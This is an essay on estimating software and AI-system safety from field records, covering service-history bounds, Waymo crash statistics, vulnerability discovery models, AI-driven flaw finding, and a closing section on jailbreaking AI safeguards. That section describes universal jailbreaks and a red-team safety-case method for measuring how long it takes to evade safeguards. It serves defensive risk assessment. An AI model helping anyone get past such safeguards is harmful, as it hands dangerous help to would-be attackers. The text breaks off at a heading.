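Schäbe and Braband, who work for the certification company TÜV Rheinland and for Siemens, derive the constant rate from a limit theorem, without needing to know what the software's faults are. Software is deterministic, but its failures can be treated as random because its inputs are random. Failures arrive at a constant average rate if the software has many faults, random inputs trigger each fault rarely and independently, the triggering process is stationary, and the system restarts after each failure.

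The conditions they draw from this are demanding. The component must have worked in an environment typical of its intended use, "including all the changes in it". Its operators must have noticed and recorded every failure, and recorded every hour of use and every period out of service. The components in the record must be similar to each other, so a component with a bug fix usually counts as a different one. In a reliability growth model, a repair is the reason to expect improvement, but in a proven-in-use argument it usually resets the count of hours to zero.

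A tally of failures can also mislead if it doesn't distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to overrule a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should, but many logs record only that it was wrong. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to use such a log conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

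The best-known failure of reasoning from service history is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Its engineers reused a whole subsystem from Ariane 4, including software that left some variables unprotected against overflow because on Ariane 4 their values were physically limited or had a large margin. They also reduced testing because of the earlier record. Ariane 5 accelerated faster horizontally, one of the unprotected values overflowed, and both the main and the back-up computer crashed. Schäbe and Braband credit the component with 116 error-free missions of about an hour each, which overstates the earlier record because Ariane 4 flew many of them after the accident. Even a thousand times as many Ariane 4 missions would not have helped, because none would have followed Ariane 5's flight path.

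### What a record without failures supports

With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of getting through T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3. A rate above 3/T would therefore have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%, so after T hours without one, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that

λ ≤ 3/T

A million failure-free hours give a bound of 3 in a million per hour.

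This formula explains a number in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. According to Schäbe and Braband, the standard requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure for the lowest of its four safety levels. Three divided by 300,000 is 1 in 100,000 per hour, the highest rate that level allows. They estimate that the Therac-25 had about 50,000 flawless hours on the day before its first accident, counting each treatment as an hour of operation. Even a much longer record can fall far short of what a standard requires. For the two highest levels, the railway signalling standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation over at least two years, together with safety analysis and detailed records of changes. The highest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, which is 300 times stricter than anything a million hours can show, so the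 rest of the support has to come from the other evidence.

The record of the hospital robot described at the beginning doesn't support the manufacturer's claim of less than one collision a year, even if nothing around the robot changes. After 9,000 trips without a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate is 1 in 3,000 trips, or 12 collisions a year at 36,000 trips a year.

The bound covers only use of the kind that produced the record. Suppose a million failure-free hours are behind a machine, and 10% of its future use will be of a new kind. Its failure rate will then be

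0.9 × λ_old + 0.1 × λ_new

The record limits the old use's contribution to the overall failure rate to 2.7 in a million per hour, but it doesn't limit the new use's contribution. If the machine fails once in 1,000 hours of the new use, its overall rate is about 100 in a million, more than thirty times the old bound. If it fails in every hour of the new use, the overall rate is one in ten. More hours of the old use wouldn't limit the new use's contribution, but about 90,000 failure-free hours of the new use would bring the bound on the overall rate down to 6 in a million, with 90% confidence that both bounds hold. For this reason *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in vehicles, estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

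Koopman (2025), who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, criticized a RAND study in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion. The study had calculated how many miles self-driving cars would need to drive to demonstrate their safety. Koopman objected that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience, as could every change in the operating environment. Another participant agreed that the assumption of an unchanging system and environment is normally wrong, but still found the calculation useful. If a company's evidence would be inadequate even if nothing ever changed, its claim is certainly too strong. The zero-failure bound can therefore refute a claim without a prediction of how the environment will behave, but it can confirm one only if the environment stays the same. Ladkin (2025), in the same discussion, noted that aerospace researchers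 had made the mileage argument almost a quarter of a century before RAND.

### One step at a time

Airliners carry passengers long before anyone could fly enough test flights to satisfy the zero-failure bound. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) offers an explanation for why this can be reasonable. The requirement is that no catastrophic failure should occur in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which may mean 100 million to a billion flights, while there might be 1,000 test flights before certification.

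Their argument begins with the possibility that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Let p be the assessor's confidence in that, based on the quality of the development process, and let q be the chance of failure per flight if there is a fault. The chance of surviving n independent flights is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

The second term approaches zero as n grows, but the first doesn't depend on n. An assessor who is 99% confident that the software is fault-free can predict at least a 99% chance of no failure over any number of flights.

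Certifiers also want some protection in case the software has a fault, so they need the flight record. Nobody knows q, so in conservative Bayesian inference the assessor states only the beliefs that he or she can defend, in this case p, and assumes the worst about everything else. A large q would probably have caused a failure already, and a tiny q will probably not cause one in the next few flights, so the worst value lies in between. With p at 90%, the results are as follows.

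| Next period, compared with all failure-free flights so far | Chance of no failure is at least |
|---|---|
| A tenth as many flights | 99.6% |
| The same number | 97.4% |
| Ten times as many | 92.7% |
| Any number | 90% |

A thousand test flights therefore support a claim about the next thousand flights but add very little to a claim about a billion. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certifiers in effect approve the first six months of operation, when few aircraft will be in service. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet. The bound in the second row applies each time, as long as the new period contains no more flights than all the earlier ones combined.

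Salako and Muhammad report that Bishop and colleagues have worked out the same idea for self-driving cars under the name "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company enlarges its fleet in stages. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recommends a similar approach for neural networks, in which operators may relax restrictions on use as confidence grows.

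I find the structure of this argument more convincing than its inputs. 

Nobody had measured p when Rushby and colleagues were writing. They proposed estimating it by asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail because of flawed requirements, and by counting how many systems in service had never failed for that reason.

The argument also assumes that future flights will resemble past ones. A growing fleet is not a problem in itself, because the calculation counts flights rather than months, but an airline that starts flying the aircraft to hotter or higher airports changes the mix of operating conditions. Even the term that doesn't depend on n can change, because software is free of faults only for a certain range of conditions. The Ariane software worked without error on every Ariane 4 flight but failed on its first flight in Ariane 5.

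### When the season changes

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* applies conservative Bayesian inference to a self-driving car that stays in one city as the seasons change. In its numerical example, the car has driven through autumn and winter without a failure and will next drive through spring and summer. The assessor wants to show that the chance of failure per driving scenario is below 1 in 1,000, and starts with 80% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 in each season. Adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility in heavy traffic, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. Because they are less common in summer, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter.

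After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in the claim is 84.4% with no winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those 1,000 winter scenarios have about the same effect as 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds little, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how much it can raise confidence.

The assumption that the environment grows calmer is plausible from winter to summer, but the car faces the opposite change every autumn. If the share of adverse scenarios rises from 9% to 14%, the assessor has no grounds for 90% confidence that the new season is no worse. Without that confidence, the method gives no reason to count the old record, and the assessor can rely only on the new season's scenarios.

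Part of the record still counts if the car's chance of failure in each kind of scenario, adverse or ordinary, stays the same and only the mix changes. The overall chance of failure can then grow by a factor of at most 14/9, or about 1.56. If 1,000 failure-free summer scenarios limit the chance of failure to 3 in 1,000, the limit for winter is 4.7 in 1,000. The old evidence loses about a third of its value. To use it, the assessor needs to know how much worse conditions are getting, but no longer has to believe that they are improving.

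This works because the summer record includes some adverse driving. If a car drives in snow for the first time that winter, the share of snowy scenarios rises from zero, so no finite factor bounds the increase, and the snow has to be treated like the new 10% of use in the earlier calculation.

### Situations nobody has met yet

Engineers can estimate how often new kinds of situation will turn up without knowing what they are. Suppose the hospital robot has made 10,000 trips, its engineers have sorted them by the type of situation the robot met, and 50 types occurred exactly once. If we pick one of the trips at random and treat it as if it hasn't happened yet, the chance that its type appears nowhere among the other 9,999 is 50 in 10,000. So the chance that the next trip brings a new type is about 0.5%. I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

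The Good-Turing estimate is valid only if the next trip comes from the same mix of situations as the earlier ones. If the hospital opens a children's ward in June, the trips from March to May don't show how often children will climb on the robot. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort situations into types. If they treat every combination of lighting, floor and crowd as its own type, far more types will occur only once.

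Nor does the estimate show how quickly novelty will decline. These two invented hospitals produce the same 0.5%:

| | 136 unusual situations, each 1 trip in 10,000 | 50,000 unusual situations, each 1 trip in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Types seen exactly once in 10,000 trips | 50 | 50 |
| Types seen exactly twice | 25 | 0 |
| Chance that the next trip is new | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| The same chance after 100,000 trips | Below 1 in a million | 0.5% |

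Experience nearly eliminates surprises in the first hospital, but even ten times as much makes almost no difference in the second. The engineers can tell the two apart by counting the types of situation that occurred twice. If there are many, the robot is starting to run out of new situations.

ISO 21448, an automotive standard, relies on unforeseen hazards becoming rarer over time. It covers dangers that arise when no part has broken, for example when a camera system works as designed but mistakes a white lorry for the sky. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers redesign the car to deal with the known hazardous scenarios, and look for unknown ones through simulation, road tests and reports from cars in service so that they can deal with those too. The standard assumes that this work will reduce the unknown hazardous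 scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable, though some will remain. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) explains that this matters more in a car without a driver, because in an ordinary car the human deals with whatever the engineers did not foresee.

Koopman doubts that the process will make vehicles safe enough. He first argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that rare surprises on the road have a heavy tail, as in the second hospital. Each one is so unlikely that it will probably never appear in testing, but there are so many that together they pose a substantial risk. A company that repeatedly drives until something fails and then fixes it could therefore work for years without making its vehicles acceptably safe.

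Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, adds that familiar things can combine into a surprise. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent set of training data includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they combine. The number of such combinations is practically unlimited, which removes the cap on N that the cautious bound for software faults relied on. Koopman also doubts that retraining reliably fixes a problem once a company has found it. He speculates that this is because the newer end-to-end learning systems are hard to correct.

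If 0.5% of trips bring something new, a company that expands its fleet and makes ten times as many trips has ten times as many new situations to handle. These situations may not be independent either, since a power cut can create one for hundreds of cars at once, and all of those cars then need help from the same remote staff.

The heaviness of the tail is an empirical question, and neither side has published the counts that would settle it. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that people often discussed the long tail without defining it or analysing its properties. Koopman himself writes that the question is whether a company can catch enough rare cases, not whether it can catch all of them. A novel situation is also not automatically dangerous, because a car that detects that it can't interpret a situation can slow down and contact a remote assistant.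 Koopman thinks robotaxis depend on this, but machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in the situations where they need help. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) concludes that companies must plan for gaps that remain after launch and keep updating the vehicles throughout their lives. It cites UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, which requires companies to track safety indicators in the field.

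### Waymo on streets and freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest public record for testing these arguments. According to Waymo, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 180 instead of about 1,020). Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

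Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes for Waymo's robotaxis than for human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, however, the robotaxis had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo's own figures, which cover a longer period and count only crashes with injuries, show an 84% reduction there.

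Waymo's data also give some support to the idea that failures become rarer with experience. An earlier count, which Waymo uses to explain its statistics, was 34 crashes in which an airbag went off over 71.1 million miles. The current total is 79 over 271.3 million. If Waymo counted in the same way both times, there were 45 such crashes in the later 200 million miles, and the rate fell from 0.48 per million miles to 0.22. The drop is too large to be chance. A growth model predicts this pattern, but it could also reflect a change in where the cars drive. The later period still had more crashes in total because it covered nearly three times as many miles.

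None of these totals is a proper proven-in-use record under Schäbe and Braband's rule, because Waymo pools the miles of many software versions. Pooling matters more for rarer harms. The total grew by about 4 million miles a week between March and June. Human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes in that distance and Waymo about 3, so a large difference can be visible even if each version lasts only one week. Human drivers would have fewer than one serious-injury crash in the same distance, so a week's record for one version is almost no evidence about serious injuries. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately, because even the pooled miles are too few. Waymo approves new software through a safety case rather than these totals, and uses the crash data as a check afterwards.

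The record is narrower than the headline figure of 82% suggests. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo had driven too few miles on freeways. Its cities also had no appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also pointed out that Waymo drove only on urban roads it had mapped in advance. Waymo's freeway rides were therefore a new kind of use, and the 82% figure does not apply to them.

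In June 2026, Waymo recalled its fleet after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). It also paused freeway rides and updated the software, according to Miller (2026) in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), which also notes that the company reported no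 injuries or collisions in the construction zone. By the end of the month, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

These events don't undermine the results from city streets. They are also weaker evidence for a heavy tail than they first appear, because road works are common and Waymo had known about the problem since at least May. They better fit Koopman's other point, that finding a problem does not guarantee fixing it. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the department found the pattern had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. A growth model assumes that each fault disappears once engineers have found it, but this one persisted. The fix may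 still have helped, but judging that would require the number of closures the cars passed correctly before and after the update.

The ban remains in force until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an entry to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they encounter. The software would have to stay the same throughout, and the closures would have to be typical of those the cars will encounter later.

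## Attackers of software after its release

Attackers deliberately search software for flaws to exploit, while the roadworks a robotaxi encounters are not meant to make it fail. Even so, researchers in the 2000s applied reliability engineering's expectation of falling failure rates to security.

### Vulnerability discovery models

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody break a program's security rules. Vulnerability discovery models predict how often people will find new ones. *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Ozment, 2007) describes how researchers fitted reliability growth models, which programmers had used on test failures for decades, to public lists of vulnerabilities. The models estimate how many vulnerabilities a program contains and how long until somebody finds the next one. A software company could use those estimates to decide how many programmers to keep on repairs,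 or when a product is secure enough.

The simplest models keep the growth models' prediction that discoveries come fastest just after release and then slow down. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) point out in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* that, if this is right, software needs little attention once discoveries have become rare, and components proven by long use are the safest to reuse.

Omar Alhazmi and Yashwant Malaiya proposed an S-shaped alternative, in which discoveries start slowly because a new product has few users and, as The Register (2006) explained, little is known about it. If Ω is the number of flaws found so far and B the total that people will ever find, then

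discovery rate = A × Ω × (B − Ω)

where A is a constant. With B at 100, the rate nearly triples between the 10th flaw and the 50th, and by the 90th it has fallen back to where it was at the 10th. Both kinds of model predict that discoveries eventually die out. They disagree about the period just after launch, when a developer has the least evidence and most wants reassurance.

### The quiet period after release

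Clark and colleagues studied 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, including Windows, several versions of Unix and Linux, and the main web browsers, using exploitable flaws that became public between 1999 and the start of 2008. For each release, they compared the time from launch to the first flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second. The first interval was longer in 431 releases, or 62%. The median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54, and 1.8 for major releases. The median time from launch to the first flaw was 110 days, and the range was from one day to more than three years.

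If flaws were found at a constant rate, the first interval would be longer in half of all releases, and the median ratio would be 1. Under a reliability growth model, that share would be slightly less than half. If the discovery rate instead rises by 54% after the first flaw, the median ratio is 1.54 and the first interval is longer in 61% of releases, so the study's two main results are consistent with each other. Its separate medians for open-source and closed-source software, 1.23 and 1.48, are both above 1, though oddly both are below the overall median.

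Clark and colleagues explain the pattern by attackers' growing familiarity with the software. Finding one flaw may teach an attacker what mistakes the programmers tend to make, or produce tools that make the next search easier. News of a flaw may also draw other attackers to the same product. The study does not separate these mechanisms, but its data on reused code support the general idea. Of the first flaws, 77% also affected earlier versions, so they had gone unnoticed through at least one previous release and can't have been especially easy to find. When the first flaw was in code new to that release, the ratio was almost twice as high as when it was in old code, which attackers had had time to study.

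Windows XP shows how much familiarity and popularity can raise the number of vulnerabilities found in software, even as it is repaired. Microsoft compared the 66 vulnerabilities found in Windows Vista's first year with the 119 found in XP over the same period, and credited its new development process with the improvement. But XP was by then about six years old, and Clark and colleagues note that only 28 were found in its own first year.

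A quiet launch is weak evidence of security. All 700 releases turned out to have exploitable flaws, but half went their first 110 days without one becoming public. Suppose a developer thinks a new product has a 10% chance of having no exploitable flaws. If a flawed product has a 50% chance of staying quiet for 110 days, a quiet start should raise that estimate only to 18%.

Developers can't rely on the quiet period either. When Clark and colleagues included releases that shipped with flaws already public from an earlier version, the median quiet period dropped to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, which is what a constant rate would produce. Their dates record when a flaw became public, and an attacker may have been using it secretly before then.

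### The record of OpenBSD

The best evidence that flaws are found less often over time comes from OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether finding and fixing flaws improves software at all, because his data could not rule out that flaws were discovered at a constant rate over long periods. The databases he used did not reliably show when each flaw had entered the code. Ozment (2005), in *Software Security Growth Modeling*, followed OpenBSD version 2.2 for 54 months and avoided that problem by tracing every flaw through the source code.

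He counted 79 flaws, or 68 if related flaws found together were treated as one discovery. Three of the seven growth models he tried fitted the set of 68 acceptably, and none fitted the set of 79. The most accurate model estimated that people had found 58.4% of the flaws, and that finding the next would take 42.5 days on average.

That percentage needs some caution. In Musa's logarithmic model, the discovery rate normally falls roughly as 1/t, so the expected total has no limit, as with the yearly risk of 1%/t discussed earlier. It is unclear what a share of such a total would mean. Ozment also called his results inconclusive, and a separate test could not rule out that the discovery rate had no trend at all.

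A longer study, *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years from version 2.3. It counted only flaws that were in the code at the start, so that new features would not distort the count. Reports of these flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, and the decline was statistically significant by the end of year six. In the fitted model, the discovery rate fell from one flaw every 20 days to one every 42. The improvement was slow, and half of the old flaws that people found had survived for at least 2.6 years after the release.

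In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Known flaws per line of code fell over time in both. Some of the fall at the end of the record may have occurred only because people had not yet found the flaws in recent releases. New code did not steadily improve, and some releases introduced many flaws while others introduced few.

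### Search effort

The two sets of findings can both fit an S-shaped curve, because Clark and colleagues measured the first few flaws in each new release, while Ozment and Schechter followed one body of old code for years. Ozment's 2005 data also show discoveries speeding up at first, probably because the number of users had jumped.

The deeper reason is that a discovery rate depends on the searchers as well as the software:

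flaws found per month = search effort × flaws remaining × ease of finding each one

A growth model treats search effort as constant. If OpenBSD 2.2 had 41.6% of its flaws left after 54 months, and they were as easy to find as the others, then 2.4 times the search effort would have kept discoveries at their original rate. Ozment thought search effort had probably grown, since interest in computer security grew rapidly in those years, but he couldn't measure it. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of security fixes in Mozilla and in Tomcat, a web server, rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. That fits the formula, although a surge in flaws could also bring in more people to fix them.

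In his 2007 paper, Ozment lists three more assumptions of these models that security data tend to violate: the code stays the same, the kinds of input stay the same, and each discovery is independent. Attackers deliberately send inputs that no ordinary user would, and when somebody discovers a new class of flaw, others look for it everywhere. Ozment concludes that a discovery model can at best describe the search conditions under which its data arose, and is unreliable once those conditions change. A falling count of flaws therefore supports a forecast only if search effort and skill stay at about their past level.

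Developers can record how long their own employees spend searching for vulnerabilities, but they have no such record for outside attackers. In *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues (2022) attacked a deliberately insecure web shop with several tools and logged the time they spent on each. A model that used those times predicted discoveries much better than the S-shaped model did.

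### From publication to attack

Most published flaws never lead to a known attack. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 495 flaws whose exploitation first became known in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws grew by 45% over the same period. The number of newly exploited flaws was equal to 1.4% of the number published, down from 2.7% in late 2023.

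Garrity also reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. The full version of his report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), gives a breakdown that makes the change look less dramatic.

| Time from publication to first known exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication or within a day | 29% | 23% |
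| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 4 years | 24% | 19% |
| More than 4 years | 13% | 11% |

Attackers exploited 38% of these flaws within a month in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The median fell largely because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were more than a year old. The share exploited by the day of publication has fluctuated without a clear trend; VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) put it at 23.6% for 2024. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted only new flaws of high or critical severity and found a sharper change, with the number of confirmed exploited flaws rising from 71 to 146 in 2025.

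Google measures time to exploitation from the release of the patch, the update that repairs the flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative average means that a large part of the danger comes before users have anything to install, though attackers may still exploit most flaws after the patch. For example, if they exploit three flaws 10 days after the patch and a fourth 58 days before it, the average is −7 days.

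None of these series shows attacks on software declining, but they also do not show attackers getting faster in every respect. The 2025 figures mostly predate the largest change in search effort so far.

### Flaws that AI models find

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. By July, these partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, and by October Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). By comparison, Ozment and Schechter recorded 140 flaws in OpenBSD over seven and a half years.

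Techzine reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. At the average rate in Shi and colleagues' data, finding 271 flaws would take about a year and a half. Two versions of a browser share most of their code, so most of the difference probably came from using Mythos. A discovery model fitted to Firefox's earlier record could not have predicted the increase.

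Miller (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that AI also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The flaw would have been present for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Its discovery is consistent with their model's estimate that about a third of the original flaws were still undiscovered in 2005, and it shows that a flaw can remain undiscovered for decades until a better searcher finds it.

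Garrity counted 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. He concludes that the danger has been real but overhyped. His count is good evidence that an AI-found flaw is no more dangerous than any other once somebody has reported it. It is little evidence about attackers who search with AI themselves, because they would not report their finds or credit the model.

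### The case for a long-run defender advantage

The same tools could eventually make software safer. Garrity argues that, for now, giving defenders access to advanced models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers exploit it first. Anthropic's decision to give vetted defenders early access rests on a similar idea. The reasoning predates these models, and Rescorla was already questioning in 2004 whether finding flaws leaves fewer for criminals to use.

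Developers can search their code before they release it, while attackers usually have to wait. A repair also removes a flaw for every user who installs it. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and a tool can find 90% of them. An attacker who uses the tool first finds 900 flaws. If the developer uses it first and fixes everything it finds, 100 flaws remain. An attacker with the same tool then finds none of them if the tool always misses the same flaws, or about 90 if every run misses a different random tenth. To keep this advantage, the developer has to search again before attackers do whenever a better tool appears, and new code must not add flaws as fast as the searches remove them.

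This is a good argument about maintained software, but its weak point is the time between finding a flaw and getting the repair onto users' machines. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*, Anthropic says a major challenge is that flaws are easier to find than to fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger of findings in open-source software gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, for totals of 37,966 and 217. The ledger probably misses some fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work. Some findings also don't deserve a fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

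A flaw exists before anyone reports it, and an attacker may find it while the report waits for a fix. The ledger suggests that separate searchers find some of the same flaws, because the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in those two months. This overlap makes the developer's first search valuable, but it also makes slow repair risky.

Attackers can study a newly published patch to learn what it repairs, then try to exploit the flaw before users install the patch. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before Microsoft patched them in July 2025, and at least three more began afterward. A company that installs updates every three months would be too late for many of the flaws in the table above. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as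 three days. Software makers are speeding up too, and Oracle has moved to monthly security patches, according to The Hacker News (2026).

AI can find flaws and write patches for them, but 1Password and Veracode have shown that these patches can introduce new flaws. The growing volume of reports also strains the institutions that help defenders decide what to fix first. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how NIST, the US standards agency, stopped scheduling detailed analysis for most entries in its national vulnerability database in April 2026. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025.

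For old systems, the argument can fail altogether. A router whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates keeps all its remaining flaws while the tools for finding them improve, so its hazard rate rises even though the router doesn't change. In the first half of 2026, 30% of the newly exploited flaws had been public for more than a year, and 11% for more than four years. Routers and similar devices also often can't run ordinary security software, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the breaches that Google's subsidiary Mandiant investigated in 2025. Attackers who planted one program on such devices stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organizations keep their logs for only 90 days.

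Attackers would also have other ways in if code had fewer flaws. Software exploits began 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. Fraudulent emails fell to 6% as automated filters improved, but fraudulent phone calls rose to 11%. Kutscher attributes most successful intrusions to human and organizational failures, and does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

The defenders' head start also depends on keeping the strongest models from attackers. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of such a model. The Hacker News reports that by October, Anthropic's safeguards on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped all 50 hacking tasks in one evaluation at the first prompt. With the safeguards lifted for vetted security testers, the same model completed 34 of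 the 50. How long the head start lasts therefore depends partly on how well the safeguards withstand attempts to get around them.

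## Attackers of AI safeguards after launch

Safeguards are measures, such as refusal training and filters, that stop users getting harmful help from an AI model. Anyone with an account can probe them at any time and easily share a technique that works. Developers most fear a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. If a model has dangerous abilities, its developer can't argue that it is incapable of harm, so the safety case depends on the safeguards and therefore on a forecast about the people who will attack them.

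### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through a safety case for a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant. The case covers misuse by novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt to cause large-scale harm counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer claims that the assistant does not raise the expected harm from such attempts above a threshold T.

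The developer first assembles harmful requests representing what a novice would need to ask. A red team, whose members earn money by getting past the safeguards, then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how many hours each member spends and how many requests the assistant has fulfilled by then. A grader scores the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model without safeguards. The team may start with the easiest requests and may use any resource a novice could, including jailbreaks for sale on black markets. Instead of banning members, which would interrupt the work, the developer tells them when they would have lost their accounts and adds the time a separate team needed to get around a ban.

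The result is a cost curve, E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests. An "uplift model" converts this time into risk. Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the novice puts in t days, and let f(t) describe how many days novices are willing to put in. With a attempts per year and an expected damage of D per success,

annual risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with it. The difference is the uplift, which has to stay below T. A novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days for r requests to an unprotected model. On a protected model the same progress takes E(r) longer, so

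p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The safeguards in this model never make success impossible. They postpone it, and the risk falls only because some people give up first.

Suppose 20 novices a year make an attempt, each needs answers to 100 requests and can get 5 a day, and anyone who gets them all has a 1% chance of success. With an unprotected model this takes 20 days, and if half the novices persisted that long, there would be 0.1 successes a year. If safeguards added 40 days and only a tenth of the novices persisted for the full 60, there would be 0.02. Without any assistance the work might take 200 days, and if one novice in 100 persisted that long, there would be 0.002. The safeguards would therefore cut the model's uplift from 0.098 successes a year to 0.018.

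### A sudden failure of the safeguards

After launch, somebody may find a universal jailbreak that the red team missed. Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst version of this, in which the safeguards stop working completely on a chosen day. The risk then rises gradually, because an attempt to cause harm takes weeks or months, and a novice who is already halfway through gets faster help only with the rest. In their example, the annualized risk takes three months to pass the threshold. The developer has committed to repairing the safeguards or restricting access within one month, which leaves two months to spare.

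The paper describes the one-month figure as arbitrary and the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It also acknowledges that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to harm that takes only a few requests to cause.

The three months also depend on other assumptions that the paper lists: the number of attempts per year is fixed, the attempts are spread evenly over time, and the release of a jailbreak changes neither their rate nor their spacing. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative. A fixed number of attempts is conservative only if the actual number will not exceed it during the period of the claim.

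### When the number of attempts grows

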